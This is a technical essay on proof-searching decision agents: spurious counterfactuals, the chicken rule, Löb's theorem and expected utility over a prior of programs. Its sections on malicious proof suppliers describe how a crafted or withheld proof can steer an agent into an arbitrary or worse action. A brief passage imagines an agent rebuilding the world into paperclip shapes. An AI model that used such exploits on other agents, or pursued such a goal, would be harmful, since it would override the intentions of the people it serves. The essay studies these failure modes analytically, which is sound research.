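Demski noticed that the agent behaves as if it had a chicken rule, though its code contains none. This happens because a proof that the agent avoids an action would let it prove arbitrarily good results for that action.

To see how much time this needs, let the search cover every proof of up to L symbols, and suppose that S has a proof of A()≠a. Two more lines turn it into a proof that a yields at least N, for any number N:

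1. A()≠a → (A()=a → U()≥N)
2. A()=a → U()≥N

The first line is a tautology, and the second follows from it together with A()≠a. If the longer proof still fits within L symbols, the agent finds it and records N or more for action a. The agent then receives at least N, by the first guarantee. This is a contradiction if we let N be one more than the utility the agent actually receives. So for every action a, S has no proof of A()≠a that leaves room for the two extra lines.

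The two lines contain the statement A()=a three times and the statement U()≥N twice. If the first statement takes 1,000 symbols to write out and the second takes 2,000, the extra length is about 7,000 symbols. The size of N hardly matters, since raising it from a million to 10^100 adds only digits, fewer than 200 symbols in total. So any proof in S that the agent avoids an action must be longer than about L−7,000 symbols.

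With an alphabet of 50 symbols, each additional symbol multiplies the number of strings by 50, so 7,000 more symbols multiply the number of computing steps in the search by a number with almost 12,000 digits. A more efficient search would apply the rules of S to theorems it had already found, and could add the two lines soon after it proved A()≠a. Abbreviations for the two programs would also shorten the search. T must still be large enough for the search to reach the extra lines, whereas an explicit chicken rule applies as soon as the search proves A()≠a.

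If the agent finds a proof of A()≠a in the last 7,000 symbols of the search, it is too late to use the proof, but both guarantees still hold because neither relies on the chicken rule.

The implicit rule also gives some assurance about the actions the agent rejects. Suppose that in Newcomb's problem the search found the spurious theorem A()=2 → U()≥5,000. S also has a short honest proof that action 2 yields exactly 1,000. Together they prove A()≠2, and two more lines give action 2 a bound of over a million. The agent would then have to receive more than a million, which no action provides. So the spurious theorem can only appear near the end of the search, too late to be combined with the honest proof. A reply under Slepnev's *A model of UDT without proof limits* (2012) describes this as the honest proofs "killing" the spurious ones.

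The agent may find spurious bounds that are too low at any time, but they have no effect. In the 5-and-10 problem, once the agent has found the valid proof of A()=2 → U()≥10, a proof of A()=2 → U()≥0 leaves the record for action 2 at 10. The Löbian argument that led the earlier agent to take the 5 also fails, because a short proof of A()=1 would now lead the agent to record a huge lower bound for action 2 and take action 2 instead.

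### What S can prove about the agent

S can still prove which action the agent takes, and therefore which actions it avoids, because S can trace the run of any program that halts, one step at a time. This was the reply to a reader of *A model of UDT without proof limits* who argued that no sound system could prove anything interesting about a program that uses the system itself. For the time-limited agent, the trace covers about T steps and takes more than T symbols to write down. The agent can't read that many symbols in T steps, so it never reaches this proof.

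Much shorter proofs may exist. Another reader of the same post cited a result about ZF, the standard axioms of set theory. For each n, ZF can prove that no proof of up to n symbols in ZF leads to a contradiction, and the length of this proof grows only polynomially with n. If S can similarly prove that its own short proofs don't lead to a contradiction, there may be a proof in S of what the agent will choose that doesn't trace the whole run. But the implicit chicken rule applies to these proofs too, so they can't be much shorter than L.

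Even after the agent has found the two honest proofs in Newcomb's problem, it can't conclude that it will take action 1. That conclusion requires that no later proof gives action 2 more than a million. We can rule out such a proof because we assume that S is consistent, but S can't prove its own consistency. A reader of the 2010 post asked why the agent can't predict itself this way, and then found this answer.

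One might try to give S the missing information by adding the agent's goal as an axiom. Another reader proposed roughly this one: if A()=a → U()=u and A()=b → U()=v are both true, and u is greater than v, then A()≠b. In Newcomb's problem, the axiom produces a contradiction:

1. The honest implications give 1,000,000 for action 1 and 1,000 for action 2, so A()≠2, and therefore A()=1.
2. Since A()=2 is false, the implication A()=2 → U()=10^9 is true.
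3. This is more than action 1 yields, so A()≠1.

The axiom applies to every true implication, including vacuous ones, whereas the agent's actual rule applies only to implications it has proved by time T. S can describe that rule without contradiction.

The agent's inability to predict itself is a disadvantage when it meets other agents. In the Prisoner's Dilemma where the oracle agent X gave up, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. Against an exact copy, S easily proves that both players make the same choice, so the agent records 2 for cooperating and 1 for defecting, and cooperates.

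Now suppose the other player uses the same method but has slightly different payoffs, so its program text is different. A reader of the 2010 post tried to show by Löb's theorem that the two would still cooperate. If S had a short proof that they make the same choice, each would prove that cooperating is better, and both would cooperate, so their choices would match. Since a proof in S that the choices match would make them match, Löb's theorem seems to imply that they do.

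Slepnev found that this argument fails because Löb's theorem requires S to prove every step of it, including the step from "each proves that cooperating is better" to "each cooperates". S can't prove that step because it can't exclude a further proof that defecting yields 42. Without a link between the two choices, the agent can prove only the worst case for each action, which is 0 for cooperating and 1 for defecting, so it defects. If the other agent reasons in the same way, both get 1 when they could have had 2. The first guarantee holds, since the agent receives the 1 that it proved. The second doesn't apply, because the payoff depends on another program as well as on the agent's action.

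### From exact values to lower bounds

The time-limited search came before the oracle and the modal method. Slepnev's slides, *Models of decision-making based on logical counterfactuals*, describe programs that look for proofs as "chronologically, the first approach we came up with". The 2010 post began as an email to a decision theory workshop. In it, Slepnev claimed credit only for the particular formalization, which built on Nesov's idea of ambient control. Ambient control in turn built on Wei Dai's UDT and on the timeless decision theory of Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of LessWrong.

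The 2010 agent looked for exact utilities, A()=a → U()=u, and limited proof length instead of the number of steps. It found every theorem with a proof shorter than the limit, so the search order made no difference, except perhaps in a tie. With a limit on steps, the search may stop partway through the proofs of a given length, and the order then determines which of those proofs the agent reaches.

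The search already contained an implicit chicken rule. Slepnev argued that the agent could never derive a contradiction from assuming that it took some other action. If it did, it would expect arbitrarily high utility from that action and take it, "which would prove the Peano axioms inconsistent or something". Fallenstein later recalled learning of this implicit version from Will Sawin, another contributor, and thought that Sawin had attributed it to Slepnev.

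Slepnev and Nesov turned to oracles in 2011 to get rid of the limit. In *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, Slepnev called the limit "a magic constant in the code" that one can't derive from the world program. Removing it from an ordinary program would not have worked, because the agent would need some other signal to stop, and if it stopped at the first theorem for each action, that theorem might be spurious.

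In January 2012, *Rational vs. real utilities in the cousin_it-Nesov model of UDT*, by the LessWrong user Karl, reintroduced the limit. Karl combined rational lower bounds with a fixed number of steps, which gives the algorithm above, apart from the tie-break and the default. One commenter thought the main merit of Karl's version was that it needed no explicit chicken rule, rather than that it worked without an oracle.

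In his slides, Slepnev calls a search through proofs up to a fixed size "almost" equivalent to the version with an oracle. However, the fixed-size search can miss an honest proof that is too long. Also, S can prove what the time-limited agent does by tracing its run, whereas the oracle agent's chicken rule prevents a sound S from proving that the agent avoids an action.

In comments under cousin_it's later post on the modal method, Demski arrived at nearly the same algorithm by starting from the difficulty of calculating expected values rather than the difficulty of comparing real numbers. Karl's agent has the text of the one world program that contains it, while Demski's has only a prior over all programs, so each bound it proves must hold for an average over infinitely many worlds.

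## Which theorems the agent should search for

Karl's agent looks only for lower bounds. In the same years, Slepnev, Nesov and others considered agents that look for exact utilities, for a proof that one action is best, or for upper and lower bounds together. All of these agents check their proofs and choose well if they find the non-spurious proofs first. They behave differently when they prove a spurious implication first, which can happen even in the 5-and-10 problem and Newcomb's problem.

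### The first exact value for each action

An agent that keeps the first exact utility it finds for each action takes the 5 if it finds the spurious theorem A()=2 → U()=0 before the genuine one. Similarly, in Newcomb's problem, a spurious value of 0 for taking only the closed box would leave the agent 999,000 worse off.

One fix is to keep the highest value instead of the first, as the 2010 agent did. Another is to keep the first value and add an explicit chicken rule, which doesn't require an oracle. *Threatening to do the impossible* (2023) gives such an algorithm, devised independently of Nesov, who had the idea first. The agent considers the actions one at a time and, for each, searches through the proofs in PA, shortest first. If it finds a proof that it does not take the action, it takes the action immediately. If it finds a proof that the action yields a particular utility, it checks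 the remaining proofs of that length and then moves on to the next action.

Suppose the shortest proof of a utility for action a has length n. Then PA has no proof of A()≠a of length n or less. If it had one, the agent would have found it and taken a, and PA could have proved A()=a by tracing the run. So the agent can't have obtained its utility for a by proving A()≠a and deriving an arbitrary utility from that.

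Garrabrant described a gap in the chicken rule in a comment under *Decision Theory* (2018), the online version of a chapter of *Embedded Agency*. The rule was developed for agents that know every consequence of what they have proved. An agent with a less complete search might prove "I take the 5, and 1+1=2" without proving "I take the 5" on its own, and a spurious argument could use the longer statement.

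The 2023 post suggests also checking somewhat longer proofs of A()≠a, for instance up to length n+100. This closes Garrabrant's gap if the missing step is short. But suppose the agent has proved a spurious value of 0 for action 2, and the proof of its real value, 10, is 10,000 symbols long. Together the two proofs give a proof of A()≠2, but it is far too long for a margin of 100, so the chicken rule doesn't exclude the spurious value.

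### A proof that one action is best

The agent could instead look for a single theorem that settles the whole comparison:

A()=a → U()=u, and A()≠a → U()≤u

In words, action a yields u and any other action yields at most u. Spurious proofs can mislead an agent that searches for theorems of this form, although such a theorem appears to be exactly what the agent needs to know. Fallenstein suspected this, and Slepnev confirmed it in March 2012 in *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*.

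Slepnev's agent doesn't search for proofs itself. It receives a proof P, checks it, and takes the action that P shows to be best. The obvious way to write this is as a program A(P), with P a proof about A(P). But P would then have to contain its own full text and more besides, which is impossible. Slepnev therefore added a program Q() that produces the proof, so that the proof only has to mention the short text of Q:

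```
def U():
    return 5 if A(Q()) == 1 else 10

def A(P):
    if P proves "A(Q())=a → U()=u, and A(Q())≠a → U()≤u" for some a, u:
        return a
    choose in some other way
```

Let X be the statement "A(Q())=1 → U()=5, and A(Q())≠1 → U()≤5". Q goes through all proofs in S until it finds a proof of X, and returns it. X and Q refer to each other, which quining allows. The agent then takes the 5:

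1. Suppose S proves X. Then Q finds a proof of X and returns it.
2. The agent checks this proof, finds it valid and takes action 1.
3. U() returns 5, so the first half of X is true. The second half is true because its premise is false.
4. S can carry out steps 1 to 3, so it proves □X → X.
5. By Löb's theorem, S proves X. Q therefore does find a proof, and the agent takes action 1.

Since action 2 yields 10, X is true if the agent takes action 1 and false if it takes action 2. So X is equivalent to "the agent takes action 1", and the agent takes action 1 if it finds a proof of X. By contrast, the theorem that action 2 yields 10 and every other action yields at most 10 is true whichever action the agent takes, but Q ignores it.

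*Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) describes the general form of this weakness, which is that if an agent obeys any proof that it will take a certain action, Löb's theorem can make it take an arbitrary action, whether an adversary supplies the proof or the agent finds it alone. If Q had looked for the corresponding statement about action 2, the agent would have taken the 10. Each choice of Q creates a different world with different theorems, so S doesn't prove that the agent takes every action, which would make S inconsistent.

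Two months earlier, in the discussion under *Rational vs. real utilities in the cousin_it-Nesov model of UDT*, Slepnev had wondered whether an agent could compare actions without naming any utilities. In Newcomb's problem it would try to prove that if taking one box leads to some unknown utility, then taking both leads to less. He added that this exact form didn't seem to work, and we can see why by writing it out:

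for every u: if A()=1 → U()=u, then A()=2 → U()<u

If the agent takes action 1, the statement is true because A()=2 is false. If it takes action 2, then A()=1 → U()=0 is true, so the statement would hold only if the payoff were below 0. The payoff is actually 1,000, so the statement is false. The statement is therefore equivalent to A()=1, and the reverse comparison is equivalent to A()=2. An agent that searched for these theorems would again choose an action because it had proved it would take that action, and it would take whichever action it tested first.

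### When the spurious proof is the shorter one

An agent can make the same mistake without a malicious Q. Suppose it searches by itself through all proofs up to some length L, but looks for a proof that action 1 is best before it considers action 2. If X (with A() in place of A(Q())) has a proof within the limit, the agent finds a proof in favour of action 1 and takes it, which makes X true. A version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length then gives a short proof of X if L is large enough, so the agent takes the 5.

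Löb's theorem can also produce good results. In *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (2022), Critch and colleagues introduced DupocBot, a program that defects unless it finds a proof of limited length that its opponent will cooperate. Two copies of DupocBot cooperate if the limit is large enough. DupocBot, like Q, looks for a proof of one particular statement and ignores the rest, so Löb's theorem can make that statement true. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026), Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues specified an exact proof system for such programs and checked their results in the proof checker Lean, although some results are conditional on open questions about proof length.

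Q takes exponential time because it goes through every proof in order. Critch and colleagues conjecture that Löb's theorem also has a more direct proof, of the form "This proof is a proof of C". If they are right, a malicious searcher might be able to write down the proof it wants instead of searching for it.

Slepnev was more worried about a searcher that misleads its agent by accident. Suppose the world program performs a long calculation before it returns 10 for action 2. The proof that action 2 is best has to follow this calculation, so it becomes longer. The spurious proof that action 1 is best doesn't need to work out what action 2 returns, so it stays about the same length and may now be much shorter than the other proof. A designer might reasonably have the agent start with the actions that are likely to have short proofs, and the agent would then choose action 1 and get 5.

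If the long calculation ends in 0 instead of 10, the same agent takes the better action, but for a bad reason, because its proof still doesn't depend on the utility of action 2.

Demski and Garrabrant also point out that spurious proofs hardly get longer as the world becomes more complicated and harder to predict. For example, an agent that is only 95% sure it faces the 5-and-10 problem can still have the usual trouble within that 95%.

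Demski commented under *Decision Theory* that people who build theorem provers don't usually think about how the order of the search might affect which theorems are true. They think of the proofs as a fixed collection to look through. If an agent acts on the first suitable proof, its prover could favour the 5 without anyone intending it.

### Upper and lower bounds together

Nesov objected that an agent using Karl's algorithm might run out of time before it had evaluated its actions precisely enough. He proposed that the agent prove a lower and an upper bound on each action's utility, keep narrowing these intervals, and act once they no longer overlap. In the earlier example, where action 1 yields π and action 2 yields 3.14, Nesov's agent would wait until it had proved that action 1's utility is between, say, 3.141 and 3.142. Nesov argued that the agent always chooses the best action if no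 two actions have the same utility.

Karl replied that he had thought of intervals first and that they don't work. Suppose that in Newcomb's problem S quickly proves A()≠1:

1. From A()≠1, S proves that action 1 gives a utility in the interval [0,0], since anything follows from a false premise.
2. S proves honestly that action 2 gives a utility in [1000,1000].
3. The intervals don't overlap, so the agent takes both boxes and receives 1,000.

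This can happen even if S is sound, because the agent doesn't take action 1, so A()≠1 is true. If the agent had searched longer, it would have found the interval [1000000,1000000] for action 1 as well, but it stopped as soon as it had an answer.

Nesov answered that the chicken rule prevents this. If the agent applies the rule with an oracle, a sound S can't prove A()≠1, so every interval S proves for action 1 must contain 1,000,000. This rules out [0,0], and the agent takes only the closed box. Karl had doubted that the repair would work with intervals, but after more thought he accepted it.

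An agent therefore needs no time limit if it uses intervals and the chicken rule, and no explicit chicken rule if it uses lower bounds and a time limit. Without an oracle, though, an agent that uses intervals can search for proofs of A()≠a only up to some maximum length before it acts, so someone still has to choose that length.

Even with the chicken rule, an agent that uses intervals never acts if two actions tie for best, because their intervals always overlap. It also never acts in the Prisoner's Dilemma if it can prove nothing about its opponent. With the payoffs used earlier, cooperating gives a utility between 0 and 2 and defecting gives one between 1 and 3, so the intervals overlap and the agent keeps searching. An agent that uses lower bounds defects when its time is up and gets at least 1.

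### What acting can test

In Karl's example, the agent rejects action 1 because the upper end of the interval [0,0] implies that action 1 can't bring more than 0. The lower end does no harm.

To justify taking action a instead of action b, an agent would like to know that a yields at least u and that b yields at most u. Taking a tests the lower bound, because it makes the premise of the theorem about a true, so the agent receives at least u if S is sound. But the upper bound on b is never tested, because taking a makes the premise of the theorem about b false, and that theorem is then true whatever b would have yielded.

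This also explains the failures of the other two rules. An exact value is both a lower and an upper bound, and an agent that keeps the first value it finds relies on the upper bound when it stops looking. Slepnev's statement X contains an upper bound on the utility of every action except action 1. In both cases, the theorem that leads the agent to reject the 10 is true only because the agent rejects it.

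Low predictions about rejected actions aren't always harmful. In the comments under *Decision Theory*, Demski imagines someone who takes 10 dollars and believes that they would have to be blind to take 5 instead. This belief is absurd, but the person is "doing fine" because 10 is the better choice. An agent that takes the 5 because it has an equally absurd belief about taking the 10 is in the same logical position, but its belief costs it 5 dollars.

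*Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* describes the same phenomenon in agents that use probabilities. A logical inductor assigns probabilities to mathematical statements by running a market in which simple programs, called traders, bet on them. A trader can deter the agent from taking an action by betting that the action would turn out badly. Because the agent doesn't take the action, the trader loses no money and can repeat the bet in the next round.

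If untested upper bounds are the problem, the agent could test them by occasionally taking the actions it rejects. A reader of *Decision Theory* suggested an agent that gives every action at least a tiny probability ε and looks for a theorem expressing its expected utility as a linear function of those probabilities. Suppose it proved that taking the 5 yields 5 and taking the 10 yields 0. It would choose the 5 with probability 1−ε and expect 5−5ε, but its actual expected utility would be 5+5ε. The theorem would therefore be false, and a sound S can't prove it.

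Garrabrant replied that the agent is in fact exploring here, and that some actions, such as shutting itself off, can't be undone. He also thought the spurious argument could arise again if the agent has a copy. Suppose the agent has a twin with the same code, and both get 0 if they act differently. Let p be the probability of taking the 10. Because the twins act alike, the agent proves that its expected utility is 5+5p. But if Löb's theorem shows that the twin takes the 5, the agent also proves that its expected utility is 5−5p. Garrabrant assumed that an agent with two conflicting functions defaults to the 5. The twin would then do the same, and the Löbian argument would succeed. The reader objected that each twin has its own source of randomness, so neither can prove that they always act alike.

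### A searcher that holds back the best proof

An agent that keeps every lower bound and takes the highest doesn't use upper bounds, so spurious low ones don't harm it.

A malicious searcher can still mislead the agent by withholding theorems. Suppose the agent gets all its proofs from a program like Q, which supplies A()=1 → U()≥5 and nothing about action 2. The agent then takes action 1. Q doesn't need Löb's theorem or a spurious proof to do this, since action 1 really does yield at least 5. If the agent's default had been action 2, it would have done better with no proofs.

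Unlike the agent that receives a proof of X, this agent has no proof that the 5 is the best it can get. It has only failed to find anything better, so it can correct the mistake by searching for itself. Once it has proved that action 2 yields at least 10, Q can't make it take the 5. To make it choose action 1, Q would have to supply a valid proof that action 1 yields 10 or more. The agent would then act on that proof or on a higher bound, and would receive at least what it had proved.

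By contrast, an extra valid proof can harm an agent that acts on the first exact values it finds, the first proof that some action is best, or the first intervals that don't overlap. Such an agent could act before reaching an honest proof that comes later in the search.

A search through all proofs in order of length eventually reaches every proof, but it takes longer to reach long ones. In Slepnev's world with the long calculation, the agent with lower bounds takes the 5 if its time runs out before it proves anything about action 2. With enough time, it finds the honest proof and takes the 10. More time doesn't help an agent that has already acted on a proof of X.

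### Attempts to keep spurious theorems out

Lower bounds make spurious theorems harmless without identifying them. Other proposals try to exclude them, so that an agent could trust upper bounds too.

One idea is to trust an implication if it has a short proof and there is no comparably short proof that its premise is false. *A counterexample to an informal conjecture on proof length and logical counterfactuals* describes a case where this gives the wrong answer. Action 1 pays 10 if PA is consistent and 0 if it isn't, and action 2 always pays 5. The agent takes action 1 if PA proves A()=1 → U()=10, and otherwise takes action 2. PA is consistent, so action 1 would pay 10. Yet PA has a short proof that it pays 0:

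1. Suppose A()=1. Then PA proves A()=1 → U()=10, because the agent takes action 1 only if such a proof exists.
2. PA can check that proof and follow the agent's code, so it also proves A()=1.
3. PA therefore proves U()=10, and with it that PA is consistent.
4. By Gödel's theorem, a system like PA that proves its own consistency is inconsistent. So U()=0.

This argument doesn't use the premise A()≠1. PA can't prove A()≠1, because the agent would take action 1 if PA were inconsistent and proved everything. So the theorem passes the test, although it gives the wrong payoff. An agent that uses lower bounds ignores this theorem, but it also takes the 5, because it can't prove that action 1 yields more.

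An agent could instead accept only theorems that S proves without using the agent's own code. Demski agrees that the 5-and-10 problem disappears if the agent reasons only about its environment, but the models are meant to work without a fixed boundary between agent and environment. Such an agent also can't prove that a differently written program always makes the same choice as it does.

*A possible resolution to spurious counterfactuals* makes the separation differently, by having the agent reason about a second, counterfactual agent that takes the action, so the real agent's choice doesn't make the premise false. This is enough for the 5-and-10 problem, but in Newcomb's problem someone has to decide whether the counterfactual agent also replaces the real one in the predictor's simulation. If it doesn't, the agent reasons like causal decision theory and takes both boxes.

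A more radical approach is to change the logic so that Löb's theorem doesn't hold. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) traces the theorem to self-referential sentences and three principles: if p and p → q are both provable, then so is q; if p is provable, then it is provable that p is provable; and if p is a theorem, then so is "p is provable". The paper applies these principles to knowledge and belief instead of provability. It shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent when they allow self-reference, and proposes two logics that avoid this. But provability in PA satisfies all three principles, so an agent could benefit only by acting on some weaker kind of belief instead of proofs in PA.

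### The four rules compared

The payoffs below are what each agent gets when the failure described in its row occurs.

| What the agent looks for | When it acts | How it can go wrong | 5-and-10 | Newcomb | What helps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| An exact utility for each action, keeping the first | When it has one for every action | It finds a spurious low value for the better action first | 5 | 1,000 | Keep the highest value, or add a chicken rule |
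| A proof that one action is best | When it has such a proof | It obeys a proof that is true only because it obeys | 5 | 1,000 | Don't act on such a proof alone |
| An interval for each action | When the intervals no longer overlap | A spurious upper bound rules out the better action; in a tie it never acts | 5 | 1,000 | A chicken rule, except for ties |
| Lower bounds, keeping the highest | When its time is up | It hasn't found the proof for the better action | 5 | 1,000 | A complete search and more time |

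## Expected utility over infinitely many possible worlds

Demski's prior is a list of all programs, U₁(), U₂(), U₃() and so on, with a weight for each, which is the probability that this program is the world. Let the weights w₁, w₂, w₃, … add up to 1. The agent's expected utility is then an infinite sum:

E = w₁U₁() + w₂U₂() + w₃U₃() + …

The search works as before, except that the theorems now have the form A()=a → E≥u. The first guarantee still holds, so if S is sound, the agent's expected utility is at least the highest u it has proved.

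### A list of programs instead of an interface

Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), the post that introduced UDT, already describes an agent with a list of programs it cares about. In its most general form, the agent's utility function assigns one value to the runs of all the programs taken together. If the agent's preferences about one program don't depend on what happens in the others, it needs only a weight and a separate utility function for each program, which gives Demski's sum. Demski's agent uses a proof search to reason about consequences, which Dai left to an unspecified "mathematical intuition subroutine".

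The list doesn't mark which programs contain the agent, or where. The agent finds out by looking for theorems of the form A()=a → U₇()≥u for each action. If program 7 ignores the agent, S can prove a bound without the premise A()=a. The agent uses this bound for every action, so it doesn't affect the comparison. If program 7 runs A(), or a program that S can prove equivalent to A(), the actions may get different bounds. Program 7 may also depend on the agent's output without containing an equivalent of A(), as in one of Dai's examples, where a subroutine always returns the first bit of that output. The search treats all these cases the same way, but it misses any connection that takes too long to prove.

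An explicit interface can even be misleading. If the world program in Newcomb's problem receives the agent's action as an input, an agent that varies only this input makes the same mistake as causal decision theory. *Controlling Constant Programs* proposes inserting the agent's own program in place of the input, discarding the information about where it was inserted, and working out every dependence from scratch.

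Dai's model of counterfactual mugging shows how the agent can affect a world in which it never acts. The agent has 100 dollars, and a predictor tosses a coin. On heads, the predictor asks for the 100 dollars. On tails, it pays the agent 10,000 dollars if it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. We can model heads and tails as two programs with weight 1/2 each. In the heads program alone, refusing contributes 50 to the expected utility and paying contributes 0. Across both programs, the expected utility is 5,050 for paying and 100 for refusing. Dai's agent therefore pays, even after it has seen the coin land heads, because seeing heads doesn't remove the tails program from its list.

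### Assigning utilities to programs

The world programs in the earlier examples returned a utility, but an arbitrary program might simulate some laws of physics and return nothing, so someone has to specify how good each possible run is. Dai called faithfully translating preferences about the physical universe into preferences about programs "a second major open problem", the first being how to reason under logical uncertainty.

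*A way of specifying utility functions for UDT* (2011) points out that we don't know the true physics of our world, and that it seems hard to detect humans, or even paperclips, in the history of an arbitrary physics program. The post suggests specifying a string of bits instead, such as a description of a paperclip's shape, and telling the agent to maximize the string's probability under the universal prior, which gives each string the total weight of the programs that output it. The agent would notice that our world is among those programs, find itself running there, and rebuild the world to look like a paperclip "from as many points of view as possible".

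This goal suits a search for lower bounds. A program has utility 1 if it outputs the string and 0 otherwise, so utilities are bounded, and a finished run that outputs the string proves a utility of 1. The post's other example, an agent that keeps paperclips and staples equally probable, needs Dai's more general utility function. It does not fit Demski's sum because the value of a paperclip in one program depends on the staples in all the others.

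The post calls its own idea scary. Someone might choose strings that describe happy human brains, and even if this worked, the result would leave out much of what people value. A commenter also doubted that the agent would influence the right thing, because a complete physical description of a computer's memory looks nothing like the string stored in it. Another commenter replied that a short program could convert one into the other. The first commenter thought that instructions for finding and reading the memory might take more data than the universe and the string together, and suggested running a computer built inside Conway's Game of Life, a simple grid simulation, and trying to read its memory from the grid. The program's length matters because each extra bit typically halves its weight. The agent would therefore care about how easily a program can read off a paperclip, which is different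 from the number of paperclips.

*Anatomy of Multiversal Utility Functions* makes a more ambitious attempt. It bases the utility function on the model of reality that people acquire through their genes or in early childhood, which is mostly about humans and their emotions. An agent with this utility function would care about anything that has a simple decoding into those concepts. Someone would then have to decide whether every simple decoding of a human life should count as a human life.

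### Bounding an infinite sum

Suppose someone has solved this problem, so that each U() in the list returns a utility, and that no utility is below 0. The agent can then find a lower bound on the infinite sum with finitely many proofs. It multiplies the weight of each world it has examined by the proven utility, adds the products, and counts every other world as 0. If the lowest possible utility is some other number m, it also adds m times the total weight of the unexamined worlds.

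As an example, let the weights be 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Action a has utility 0.6 in world 1 and 0 in every other world. Action b has utility 0.2 in world 1 and 1 in every other world.

| Worlds examined | Bound for a | Bound for b | Weight left | Action if T fell here |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.50 | a |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.25 | b |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.475 | 0.125 | b |
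| all | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0 | b |

An agent that stops after one world takes a, which has an expected utility of 0.30, when b would have given 0.60. If it considered one more world, it would take b.

S may also prove something about infinitely many worlds at once. Here it could prove by induction that b yields 1 in every world after the first, which gives the exact value of 0.60. In a list of all programs, most worlds share no such pattern.

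The implicit chicken rule still works even if a proof of A()≠a yields a spurious bound in only one world. If that world has a weight of one millionth, a spurious utility of a billion there adds 1,000 to the bound for a, and the agent takes action a. The agent should therefore keep bounds that look impossibly high rather than cap them at the largest utility that can occur.

### The most that unexamined worlds can cost

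Suppose all utilities are between 0 and 1, and each world's utility depends only on the agent's action. A world is settled for an action when the agent has proved the exact utility the action brings there. If worlds with a total weight of 1−ε are settled for every action, the agent's chosen action has an expected utility within ε of the highest. To prove this, let a be the action the agent takes and b an action with the highest expected utility. Let E(a) be the true expected utility of a and R(a) the bound in the agent's record, and define E(b) and R(b) in the same way.

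1. Each settled world contributes at least its true share to R(b). The other worlds have total weight ε and pay at most 1, so they add at most ε to E(b). Therefore R(b) ≥ E(b)−ε.
2. The agent chose a, so R(a) ≥ R(b).
3. The agent takes a and S is sound, so every theorem behind R(a) has a true conclusion. Therefore E(a) ≥ R(a).
4. Putting these together, E(a) ≥ R(a) ≥ R(b) ≥ E(b)−ε.

Spurious implications don't affect the argument, because a spurious bound for b can only raise R(b), which the agent's choice then has to match.

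The proof uses the settled worlds only for b. We settle worlds for every action to make sure the best one is included, since we wouldn't need the search if we already knew which action was best.

With the weights in the example, settling ten worlds gives ε = 1/1024, so the agent loses less than 0.001 in expected utility. This is compatible with the g(e) argument, which only ruled out a rule that is always exactly right. In general we can't improve on the bound ε. Suppose a has utility 0.01 in world 1 and 0 elsewhere, while b has utility 0 in world 1 and 1 elsewhere. An agent that has settled only world 1 has ε = 0.5, and it chooses a and loses 0.495.

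If an action's lead is larger than what the remaining worlds could add to any other action, it has the highest expected utility. After three worlds in the earlier example, b leads a by 0.175, and the remaining worlds could add at most 0.125 to a, so b is the better choice.

### Worlds settled for only one action

The agent may settle a world for one action long before it does so for another. An action that ends a program early is easier to prove things about than one that sets off a long calculation. Keep the same weights, and suppose the payoffs are these:

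| | World 1 | World 2 | Later worlds | Expected utility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Action a | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.325 |
| Action b | 0.6 | 1 | 0 | 0.55 |

After world 1, the bounds are 0.25 for a and 0.30 for b, and the agent would correctly take b. If it then settles world 2 for a but not yet for b, the bound for a rises to 0.325 and the agent switches to a, even though world 2 strongly favours b. The switch lowers its expected utility by 0.225.

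One repair is to count a world only when it is settled for every action. The agent then ignores its theorem about a in world 2 and stays with b. The proof that it loses at most ε still works if we restrict the record to those worlds. But the agent is no longer guaranteed to receive at least the highest utility it has proved. Suppose a provably yields utility 1 in world 1, and S can't prove b's utility there. World 1 then never counts, and the agent may give up a proven expected utility of 0.5 because b has slightly higher utility in world 5.

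The bias grows if the assumed minimum is very low. If the agent knows only that utilities are at least −1,000, then a proof that a has utility 0 in world 2 makes a's bound 250 higher than b's. The agent may then choose a merely because it is more predictable. A quick proof that b's utility in world 2 is at least −1 would remove almost all of this advantage, so an agent with a low minimum gains a lot from looking for weak bounds first.

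### What the bounds require

Utilities need a known minimum because a single unexamined world could otherwise outweigh all the worlds the agent has examined. In the example, world 20 has a weight of only about one millionth, but a utility of minus a billion there would lower the expected utility by about 950. Without a minimum, no finite collection of theorems about individual worlds gives a lower bound on the expected utility.

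The agent also has to know the weights, or at least lower bounds on them. A common choice is to give a program of n bits the weight 2⁻ⁿ, in a programming language where no program is the beginning of another. The weights then add up to at most 1. If the total is less than 1, the agent doesn't need to divide by it, because that would change every action's expected utility by the same factor.

*A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth, 2022) discusses two well-known problems with this kind of prior, which Ray Solomonoff introduced in the 1960s. The first is that the prior isn't computable, though this is less serious here than it sounds. The weight of a single program is easy to compute, but the probability of a given output is hard to compute because it is a sum over all the programs that produce that output. As Leike and Hutter note for the version that AIXI uses, a program can approximate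 such sums from below, and if no utility is negative, weights that are too small still give valid lower bounds.

The second problem is that the prior depends on the choice of universal machine, that is, the programming language. A world with weight 1/2 in one language may have weight one millionth in another, and two agents that differ only in their choice of language may take different actions. An agent program that takes no input can't rely on the usual reply, that different priors converge with more data, because it gets no data.

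A list of all programs also includes many that never return a utility, and these need a value too. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) examines the corresponding question for AIXI, some of whose hypotheses stop making predictions after a while. No algorithm can filter these hypotheses out. One can interpret the missing predictions as a chance that the agent dies, or as total ignorance about what comes next. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that missing predictions tend to coincide with a chance of death.

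The interpretation can change which action is best. In one of Wyeth and Hutter's examples, action 1 pays 1 in every round. Action 2 pays 2, but each time the agent chooses it, the program stops instead with probability 1/2. The reward in round t is weighted by 1/2ᵗ. If stopping means no further reward, always taking action 1 is worth 1 and always taking action 2 is worth 2/3. If we ignore the runs that stop and rescale the probabilities of the others, always taking action 2 is worth 2. Wyeth and Hutter also mention earlier work on agents whose rewards are all negative. Such agents behave suicidally if death counts as 0, because every other outcome is worse.

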